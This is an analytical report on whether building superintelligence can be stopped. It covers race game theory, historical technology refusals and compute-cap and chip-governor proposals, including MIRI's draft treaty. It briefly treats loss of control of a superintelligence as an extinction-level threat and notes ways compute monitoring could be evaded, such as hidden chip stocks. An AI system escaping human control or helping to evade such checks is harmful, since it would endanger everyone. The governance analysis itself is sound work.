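*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a real race to build superintelligence would be a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma". A state has reason to race only if superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage. But a system that powerful would also be the most dangerous to lose control of, and the prospect of it might provoke a rival to attack before the system was finished. The argument is strong if governments accept both premises. The paper acknowledges, however, that a government might rationally accept some risk to all of humanity if it thought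 defeat by a rival was more likely.

When rivals are unequal, the weaker one may determine whether anybody races. Suppose that the leading state would win 88 percent of the time if both paused, and that C is 2. The leader then does best by pausing, whatever its rival does. But the weaker state raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing, and it gains on average despite the added danger.

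The model's conclusion does not extend to never building superintelligence. Two states that pause get 0.50 each because one of them eventually wins safely, and the model includes no payoff for a permanent ban, under which nobody would win. It also leaves out politicians who may care more about the next election than about their country's long-term interest. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make pausing harder to sustain.

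### What verification changes

In the stag hunt, a government has to decide how far it trusts its rival. If q is the probability that the rival will pause, pausing pays better when

0.50q − 0.19(1 − q) > 0.33q − 0.03(1 − q)

which is true when q is above about 48 percent. Inspections could make the difference here simply by showing each government that the other had paused.

In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust is enough, because cheating a rival that is certain to pause still yields 0.57, compared with 0.50 for pausing too. Suppose that inspections have a probability d of exposing a secret race early enough for the other state to join it on equal terms. The expected payoff from cheating is then 0.57 − 0.29d, which is less than 0.50 when d is above about 24 percent. Even fairly unreliable inspections could therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But they would have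 to expose the race early enough for the other state to respond, and its threat to do so would have to be believable.

Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, because outsiders could monitor its energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers. This makes verification promising as long as the work needs such large facilities. It also removes the racers' hope of getting far ahead in secret.

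*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes simulation games about AI races. Cooperation was a major challenge in these games. A good outcome was most likely when participants recognised the problem early, built trust over years and finally made agreements with robust verification. Races also broke out between companies alone, especially when governments gave them broad freedom and ignored the risks. Such games show how people reason about a race, but participants don't face the real consequences of losing one.

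### "If we don't, someone else will"

People at AI companies often defend their work with this sentence, usually adding that the someone else would be less responsible. Its truth depends on the number of rivals. Suppose that ten companies each have an independent 30 percent chance of building a superintelligence by some date. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97 percent

If one of the ten companies gives up, the chance falls only to 96 percent. If there were only two companies, one giving up would lower it from 51 percent to 30 percent.

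Each of the ten companies is right that quitting alone would make little difference, but only because the others would continue. If all ten quit, the chance of superhuman AI would be zero. This argument therefore gives a company a reason not to quit alone, but no reason to oppose a rule that would stop all ten.

The calculation also treats the companies as independent, but they influence one another. Drago points out that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable, and that the release of ChatGPT set off the current investment boom. If a leading company stops, it may therefore remove more than its own share of the risk, because its rivals lose a source of ideas and feel less pressure to hurry.

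When people argue that another country will build superintelligence if theirs doesn't, they usually mean China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. It warns that the United States could provoke the race it fears, since a country that feels threatened by American plans may start its own programme. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, opposes a pause and cites the Chinese company Alibaba, which has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than 53 billion dollars of investment. This is good evidence of Alibaba's ambitions, but it doesn't establish what the Chinese government would do if the United States offered a verified pause.

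### When belief in a race causes one

The stag hunt shows how a belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling. If each of two governments is sure that the other will race, both race. With the same technology and interests, both would pause if each were at least 48 percent confident that the other would. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, both race whatever they believe about each other. Optimism is still risky in the stag hunt, because a government that pauses when its rival races gets −0.19, the worst payoff in the table.

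Believing that superhuman AI is inevitable may also affect who works on it. Drago argues that AI companies are short of exceptional researchers, and cites reports that Meta offered one of them more than a billion dollars. If these researchers think the outcome is fixed, they have less reason to refuse a job or build something else. Voters are also unlikely to demand an alternative if they don't see one, and Dotson (2015) treats the belief that certain technologies are unavoidable as a barrier to democratic control.

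### From possible to inevitable

To show that superhuman AI is inevitable, a determinist has to show that people could build it, that someone with the means will eventually want to, and that nobody will stop them. This argument is stronger over longer periods. If the chance that restraint fails is a steady 1 percent a year, the chance that it fails within a century is 63 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it is about 10 percent. Restraint can last indefinitely only if the yearly chance of failure keeps falling, which is hard while the technology gets cheaper.

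Even if every company and every government could refuse to build superhuman AI, humanity as a whole might not be able to, because no one makes the decision for all of them. They would need some way to decide together, such as a treaty that its members can verify and enforce, and we can't tell from logic alone whether people will create one in time.

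## The historical record of technologies refused, delayed or spread

Governments and scientists have tried to stop other technologies and sometimes succeeded. Their record is the best available evidence on whether anyone could stop superhuman AI. Determinists and their critics both cite this history, but they tend to cite different parts of it.

### Inventions with more than one inventor

On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted almost identical telephone designs to the US patent office. The office recorded Bell's papers as its fifth filing of the day and Gray's as its thirty-ninth, and Bell got the patent. Barnett and colleagues also cite the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain developed independently and first ran about a month apart in 1937.

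The sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 multiple discoveries, meaning discoveries that more than one scientist made independently. The University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives his example of Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. Merton concluded in 1961 that every discovery is in principle multiple, and that those made only once are the ones that need explaining.

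Two studies have tried to measure how often separate inventors or scientists make the same advance. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found some kind of plausibly independent rival effort for 105 of them. For 72, or 38 percent, more than one inventor succeeded or came close. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) looked for scientific papers that had each displaced the same earlier paper in later citations, and found that breakthroughs tend to come in groups. For instance, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both reworked Gödel's incompleteness result within about a year of each other. This method can overcount cases of the same discovery, because two papers can displace the same predecessor with quite different ones.

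Ordinary discoveries are far less likely to have a second, independent discoverer. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, estimates that 2 to 3 percent of scientific papers are independently duplicated, compared with only about 0.02 percent of US patent applications. If the chance that somebody else makes a discovery stays at 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody makes it within 20 years is 54 to 67 percent. For a problem that everyone recognises as important, the yearly chance might be 10 percent, which would lower the chance of a 20-year gap to 12 percent. Superhuman AI is clearly such a problem, since several of the world's largest companies are already trying to build it.

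Merton (1963) himself qualified the idea in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, writing that discoveries are inevitable only under "still poorly identified" conditions, one of which is that enough competent people work on the problem. Suppose each team has a 1 percent chance of solving it in any year. The average wait is then about a year and a half with 100 teams and about 20 years with five. A restriction that drives most teams away could therefore delay the solution considerably, even if a few carry on.

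### Controls that failed

Barnett and colleagues give three examples of controls that failed. Catholic monarchies in the 15th and 16th centuries licensed printers and censored books, but Protestantism still spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs to Europe and the United States. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which had a back door for officials. *Restricting dangerous research* describes how that policy failed. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved oversight of most commercial encryption from the State Department to the Department of Commerce, and after a court case the government could no longer enforce export controls on encryption code.

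In each case the authorities were trying to contain something that already existed, was cheap to copy, and was immediately useful to those who obtained it. Jeffrey Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that it is much easier to prevent an innovation than to prevent its spread. Innovation needs capital, skilled people and a stable legal system, while an imitator already has the designs and knows that they work. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly argues that avoiding the training of dangerous AI models would cost far less than containing them afterwards. The failed controls are therefore good evidence about what would happen once copies of a superhuman model were in circulation, but weaker evidence about whether people could refrain from training one.

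### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different species. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford combined DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents with genes from a gut bacterium. Some of Berg's colleagues feared that bacteria carrying such DNA might escape and spread cancer.

Berg and a small group met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974 and called for a halt to some experiments. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the halt covered work with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but that the moratorium was "universally observed". In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at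 Asilomar in California and agreed on terms for resuming the work. The US National Institutes of Health issued its safety rules in 1976.

Almost every molecular biologist wanted to use recombinant DNA. The 1974 pause on some of these experiments held because few laboratories were able to do them, and the researchers knew one another and depended on the same journals and funders. No one is known to have done a forbidden experiment during the pause, though Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, while the pause was in force. From 1976, the company Genentech sold shares to investors on the technique's commercial prospects. Biologists have since done millions of such experiments without a documented hazard to public health.

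The organisers always meant to restart the work, so each laboratory gave up only some time. The episode shows that a small scientific community can stop quickly without a law, but not that the same people would have abandoned the method for good.

### Cloned and edited children

Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys by a similar method two decades later, so cloning a person is probably possible, though many pregnancies would fail. Few people want it apart from some infertile couples and bereaved parents, most of whom have other ways to have a child. Many countries ban it, and doctors regard it as dangerous to the baby. A company linked to a religious sect announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person in the 30 years since Dolly.

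Germline editing means changing an embryo's DNA so that the child's descendants inherit the change. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and campaigns for an international agreement on AI, says in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that tens of thousands of people could do it alone. He says a taboo stops nearly all of them, because anyone caught loses funding and standing.

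In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, and a third edited child was born later. He had tried to make the children resistant to HIV, although clinics already had simpler ways to keep a father from passing on the virus. He went ahead despite the taboo, and most of the world learned of the project only after the twins' birth. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. No rush of imitators followed, which suggests that more than the lack of a first example had been holding others back.

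### Biological weapons

The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, but it has no inspectors. Countries began signing it in 1972, and it took effect in 1975.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but had little proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

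For well over a decade, the Soviet Union gained whatever advantage biological weapons offered while the United States kept its promise. The United States could tolerate this because it had nuclear weapons, which are faster and more predictable and do not infect the side that uses them. The ban has probably reduced the number of biological arsenals, but it relied on a substitute that most governments would find acceptable only because they doubted that germs were much use in war. A state that gave up superhuman AI and later discovered that a rival had been breaking the agreement for 15 years might not be able to recover.

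### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a harder test because they give a state a large military advantage as soon as it has them. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now.

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Ten states built a bomb, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. About 70 percent of the programmes therefore never produced a weapon, though some states had done little more than consider building one.

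Making the fuel for nuclear weapons takes large plants, which spies and inspectors can often find. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 provided for inspections, and the United States pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes. American protection gave those allies a partial substitute for the bomb. The system failed where a state felt most threatened or had no such protector. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined, broke its terms, left and tested a bomb in 2006.

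No state with a strong lead has given up its weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a short period after the Second World War when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. Under the American plan of 1946, an international authority would have controlled nuclear materials, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. The review cites the argument that rivals will consider a proposal unfair if it locks in one country's lead.

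Secrecy didn't work for long either. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made whole categories of nuclear information secret by default, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites it as a precedent for restricting some AI research. But Soviet spies had sent home the design of the plutonium bomb before the act was passed.

States did limit the size of their nuclear weapons. The physicist Edward Teller planned a weapon of 10 gigatons, which Maas puts at 670,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The largest bomb ever exploded, in a Soviet test in 1961, had about a two-hundredth of the power of Teller's planned weapon. Beyond a certain size, a bigger bomb is of little extra use to a state, so states gave up little by accepting this limit. It is far from clear that gains in AI capability would stop being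 useful in the same way.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, and life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to make mirror cells, called on others not to create them.

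Mirror bacteria would have real but modest benefits. Mirror-image proteins last longer in the body, which could make them good drugs. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* explains that companies could grow mirror bacteria in tanks to mass-produce these proteins. Chemists can already make some of these molecules without a living cell. The article adds that enthusiasm faded once synthetic biologists discussed the idea with specialists in other fields.

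Nobody has agreed on a binding rule about mirror life. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that participants at a 2025 conference signed a statement against creating it unless research convincingly shows that it poses no severe risk, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not immediately imposed a moratorium. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, and regulating the key enabling technologies later.

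Researchers disagree about how early to stop the work that leads towards a mirror cell, because that work also has harmless uses. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make them was growing and that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts.

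The effort to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria is the closest parallel to refusing superintelligence, because people are trying to rule out something that does not exist yet and that could harm everyone, including whoever makes it. But no laboratory could have made a mirror bacterium in the past two years, so no one able to make one has yet had to refrain.

### Temptations that people resisted

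A wider sample comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course and effects of AI. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology, but held back because of harms that would fall on others. The researchers look for candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then choose a promising one and answer a standard set of questions about it. Heninger has completed three case studies, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value at stake in each:

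- Solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, could be worth 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year by mid-century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has blocked even small experiments.
- Nuclear power could save some countries 1 to 10 billion dollars and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
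- Challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, could have saved 1 to 10 trillion dollars and at least 100,000 lives during the Covid-19 pandemic. Ethics boards rarely allow them, and the first one for Covid-19 came after several vaccines already had approval.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms were powerful, especially when regulators could enforce them, and that scientists had unusual influence early on. That influence can also end a taboo. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

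Regulators had reason to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something good. Restraint could also sustain itself. Opponents of geoengineering experiments argued that nobody had shown the method to be safe, but only experiments could show this. Countries that built fewer nuclear plants had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

AI Impacts says the main weakness of its evidence is that it is unclear who could have captured this value. Some benefits were private, such as the money saved by replacing coal with nuclear power, but others, such as better public health, would have been spread across society. Geoengineering would cost its sponsor 1 to 10 billion dollars a year and benefit the whole world. It is also unclear whether Pfizer would have earned much more by finishing its vaccine earlier. An AI company, by contrast, can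 charge customers for what its model does.

The project's definition also leaves out one of the main reasons for restraint over superintelligence, because it covers only harms to other people. A government or company that lost control of a superintelligence would suffer along with everyone else, which should make restraint easier than in these three cases, provided the builder believes in the danger.

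Maas has a much longer working list. In a forum comment, he put it at about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed analysis. They include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. People dropped these technologies for various reasons, such as cost, doubts that they would work and quarrels between ministries. He sees genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only a few cases. Accidental abandonment is poor evidence that people can refuse a technology on purpose, but it is evidence against the idea that every promising technology gets built on schedule.

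### AI beside the other cases

The table compares the main cases. Most of its entries are rough judgements.

| Technology | Advantage forgone | Substitutes | Who could do it | Ease of detection | Restraint so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Large, but only postponed | Other experiments | A small number of laboratories | Fairly easy in a small field | Less than a year, by design |
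| Human cloning | Small and slow | Fertility treatment, adoption | Many laboratories | Hard before a birth | 30 years, no confirmed breach |
| Germline editing | Small so far, and slow | Embryo screening | Tens of thousands of people | Hard before a birth | Breached in 2018, then mostly held |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Dozens of states | Hard | Since 1975, with a huge Soviet breach |
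| Nuclear weapons | Large and quick | An ally's protection, for some | Dozens of states | Fairly easy, because of the fuel plants | Most states hold back, nine do not |
| Mirror bacteria | Modest, and years away | Chemical synthesis | Nobody yet | Hard | Two years, untested |
| Solar geoengineering | Very large, but shared by all | Cutting emissions | Many states | Easy at full scale | Decades |
| Superhuman AI | Possibly very large and quick | Narrower AI, for some purposes | A few companies and states, more as costs fall | Easy for huge data centres, harder for small ones | None that has lasted |

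The size and speed of the advantage AI offers make restraint much less likely. Maas finds that states and companies gave up technologies more readily when development took a long time, the payoff was uncertain and there was nothing to sell along the way. AI developers, by contrast, can sell every intermediate model. But a government that shares Aguirre's doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence would lose less by holding back than the table suggests.

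Narrower systems might supply much of what people want from superintelligence, including new medicines and cheaper goods, but a general who expects to face a superintelligence would find them a poor substitute. An ally's protection helped persuade some states to do without nuclear weapons. A share in another country's AI might similarly persuade countries that are behind to stay out of a race, but it gives the leading country no reason to stop.

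Few companies can train the most capable models today, and they buy their chips from a small number of manufacturers. In that respect AI is much closer to nuclear weapons than to germline editing, but falling costs will bring in more developers. Many researchers have also built their careers on AI, and AI Impacts doubts that a taboo could form among them as it did in the tiny field of geoengineering.

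A data centre that draws a gigawatt is hard to hide. But AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear reactor under construction is easy to recognise. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

Restraint over superhuman AI might also have to be nearly perfect. Partial restraint is worth having with nuclear power, since two power stations produce roughly twice the waste of one, and with germline editing, since three edited children are no danger to their neighbours. But if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could threaten everyone, a taboo as strong as the one on germline editing would not be enough. Bourgon also notes that the destruction of two cities made the danger of nuclear weapons obvious from the start. Nothing comparable has happened with AI, and he thinks agreement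 depends on leaders coming to share an understanding of the risk.

### Forgotten refusals and short histories

People are more likely to remember the technologies they built than the ones they refused. Suppose that governments seriously considered 100 technologies, built 50 and refused 50, and that historians remember 90 percent of those built but only 10 percent of those refused. The historians would know of 45 built technologies and five refusals, and would conclude that governments refuse one technology in ten when they actually refused half. Maas thinks that this bias makes us too pessimistic about restraint.

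His list and the AI Impacts list have the opposite bias, because he and AI Impacts were both looking for cases of restraint. A technology that would never have worked can look like one that people wisely declined. Nobody has a complete list of the technologies that people could have built and wanted to build, so these lists can show that restraint occurs but not how often.

Barnett and colleagues accept human cloning as an apparent exception, but object that it has been feasible for only about one generation. Some arithmetic supports them. If the chance of a first cloned birth were 9.5 percent a year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 30 years. Thirty years without one therefore cannot exclude a yearly risk that high, and at that rate the ban would almost certainly fail within a century. They add that cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage.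 This objection is more important, because even a longer period without cloning would not show whether people can resist a strong temptation.

Other refusals lasted much longer and still ended. Maas lists a 250-year ban on firearms under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, though some historians describe it as tight control rather than a ban. Japan had few foreign enemies in that period, and it rearmed soon after American warships arrived in 1853. In the early 1990s the US defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and put the money into more practical computing. In hindsight this was at most a delay, though it might have looked like a refusal at the time.

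Whether delay is good enough depends on what people want from it. The biologists of 1974 wanted time to work out safety rules, and they got it. A ten-year pause could be a success for people who want more time for research on controlling AI, but not for those who want nobody ever to build a superintelligence.

*Can a technology really be stopped?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the United States strictly regulates dozens of industries and that every state requires an exam for hairdressers. This is evidence that governments can enforce detailed rules on a great many people, although they were regulating activities they wanted to continue, not trying to stop them.

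These cases show that people sometimes refuse a technology they could have, even when a great deal of money or many lives are at stake. But they have rarely faced that choice with a technology that would give its builder a large advantage within a few years. Nuclear weapons are the closest example, and most of the states that held back did so after others had already built them. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the most to gain, both built them.

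## Attempts since 2025 to limit how capable AI becomes

Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown as one possible bottleneck to AI progress. They think misuse, accidents or a public backlash could lead governments to cap capability, and that one large accident or credible near miss might make further scaling politically impossible even while it was still technically easy. They see competition and the lack of any global body that could enforce a limit as obstacles to a cap. A country that regulates alone may also lose developers to places with weaker rules. They call harmonised international standards an "elusive, perhaps unrealistic, target".

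A limit on AI capability stops people from building systems above a certain level of capability, or restricts how quickly they can reach that level. Most AI safety policy doesn't set such a limit. A law may require a company to publish a safety plan, submit a model for testing or keep it off the market, but still allow the company to train a more capable one.

### Aguirre's four measures

In March 2025 Aguirre proposed four measures for governments to adopt together. The first is a standard way of counting computation. Developers would report the FLOP used for any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10^18 FLOP a second, roughly the speed of 1,000 H100 chips. If a developer uses a large model's output to train a small one, the small model's total includes the computation that went into the large one. Otherwise, a developer could exceed a limit with one model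 and use its output to train another that appeared to be within the limit. Trial models that developers discard don't count, so a company could still use far more computation than the limit on experiments.

The second measure is a pair of legal limits on computation, called compute caps. Aguirre would start with caps of 10^27 FLOP in total for any model's output and 10^20 FLOP per second for a running system. The first cap was higher than the computation used in any training run at the time, and Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of it.

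The speed cap of 10^20 FLOP a second is also generous. By Carlsmith's central estimate, it matches the computing speed of 100,000 human brains. A superintelligence, as Genewein and colleagues define it, would need about that much to do the work of 10,000 experts ten times as fast. A system with software as efficient as the brain's might therefore qualify as a superintelligence without exceeding the cap. Aguirre accepts that computation is a very imperfect proxy for capability and expects regulators to adjust both figures.

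Aguirre's third measure is strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if nobody can prove negligence. Courts already apply this standard to explosives and wild animals. He would extend it to AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive, provably safe or at least ten times below the caps. The threat of a lawsuit may deter a company from causing harm it could be made to pay for, but it does little to prevent a catastrophe whose damages would exceed any company's means. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks, and wants it mainly because legislators could introduce it quickly. By comparison, the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to law.

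The fourth measure is tiered regulation. In the table, a "safety case" means a documented argument that the risk of major harm is below a set level.

| Type of model | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one of them, like AlphaFold | Nothing | Sometimes a safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
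| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| Above either compute cap | Banned | Banned |

Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little under these rules. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, he points out that many of the best scientific systems are narrow and use far less computation than the caps allow. He concedes that curing every disease would take longer, and calls this "a real cost".

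### Why chips are the lever

Anyone can copy software and send it abroad, but chips are hard to make. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of those used for AI. Only a few firms, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, design these chips. A government that wants to know who could train a very large model can start with these companies' sales records. It can also look for the largest data centres, which are easy to see.

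The chips could also enforce a cap themselves. Each would hold a secret cryptographic key with which to sign messages to a "governor", which might be the manufacturer or a public agency. Aguirre describes several functions this would make possible:

- **Location.** A chip that returns a signed message within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the station that contacted it, because no signal travels faster than light.
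- **Connections.** A chip could refuse to link to any chip that is not on an approved list. Training a large model requires very fast links among thousands of chips, so this would limit the size of a run.
- **Metering.** The governor could license a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip would stop until it received a new licence.

Several authorities could share control, so that a chip would need permission from both the US and Chinese governments. Aguirre believes current chips already have the hardware for a first version, and compares it to Apple's lock on stolen phones.

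Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Bourgon leads, are less confident. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they note that remote checks are at an early stage and that owners could decline to update their chips' software. They want inspectors to have continuing physical access, at least at first. Governments would also have to find the chips already in use, because a hidden stock large enough to train a superintelligence is dangerous even if they track every new chip.

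American export controls show how hard it could be to limit AI capability. The United States already restricts sales of certain Nvidia chips, but its legislators are still arguing about where some of them went. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in which members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of these chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it.

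### How long a cap lasts

Suppose that a dangerous capability would take 10^29 FLOP to train with today's methods and that the law caps training at 10^27. The cap prevents it until algorithms become 100 times as efficient. At sixfold gains a year, the higher of the estimates that Genewein and colleagues cite, this takes

ln 100 / ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years

The table gives the time for other requirements and other rates of progress, including the 1.5-fold rate that some critics expect in the long run.

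| Computation needed with today's methods | Gains of 6 times a year | Gains of 3 times a year | Gains of 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the cap | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 100 times the cap | 2.6 years | 4.2 years | 11.4 years |
| 1,000 times the cap | 3.9 years | 6.3 years | 17 years |

The delay from the cap is much shorter, because developers would also have needed time to reach the capability without it. If the largest training run today uses 10^26 FLOP, computation grows 3.75-fold a year and efficiency grows sixfold, then effective compute grows 22.5-fold a year, and developers would reach the capability in about 2.2 years without a cap. The cap of 10^27 FLOP would delay them by only about four months, or about 16 months if efficiency grew threefold a year. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would delay them by about 20 months even with sixfold gains.

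Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms. If algorithms improved sixfold a year for five years, the agency would have to lower it from 10^27 to about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which 50 H100s could perform in a month. Inspectors would then have to watch small companies as well as giant data centres. Aguirre acknowledges that a limit on computation would not stay useful for long if leading models kept improving by even 2.5-fold a year, the rate he cites for image recognition.

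A cap might change how fast efficiency improves. Developers who couldn't build larger models would have more reason to improve small ones, which would weaken the cap faster. On the other hand, they couldn't benefit from methods that help only in very large runs.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI wants a much stricter limit. *The Problem* (MIRI, 2024) argues that human extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like present methods, and that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it. Many AI researchers put the risk far lower, but MIRI's treaty drafters argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt.

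Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Some public models already exceed the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, outside a monitored site. Someone with a hidden cluster of that size, running at full speed, could easily do a run that should have been monitored, since 10^22 FLOP would take about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10^24.

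The drafters also want to ban research that makes general AI systems more capable, because better algorithms would otherwise make any fixed limit ineffective. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a single chip could do the work of those 16 after about two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps, and by one estimate the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. The drafters think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

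This part of the plan may already be out of date, because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. The plan acknowledges that once a system can largely automate that research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require much more intrusive inspection.

A country that defied the ban would face sanctions and, if those failed, action to disrupt its projects. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of success at making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The drafters concede that their plan would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist and suggest starting with measures that build trust between governments.

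Aguirre's cap would be easier to adopt because it would stop little that companies are doing now, but for the same reason it might delay more capable AI by only months. MIRI's cap would take effect immediately and last longer, but it would require policing research.

### Open-weight models and restraint by one country

MIRI's draft has to cover the whole world because other developers are close behind the leaders. Some of them release open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap varies by skill,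 and in October Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

If one leading company stopped today, by March 2027 anyone might be able to download a model as good as its best public one. If every American company stopped, Chinese developers could catch up at about the same time and then keep advancing. In 2025, MIRI's drafters similarly estimated that an American pause would gain about six months.

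The true lead is probably longer than three months, because companies also have stronger unreleased models. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a later agreement could restrain only its successors. A cap on training would still apply to developers of open-weight models, since they need the same chips as everyone else.

### Public calls for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre runs, launched its Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and the public strongly supports building it. The Statement doesn't specify who would judge whether these conditions had been met or how to enforce the ban.

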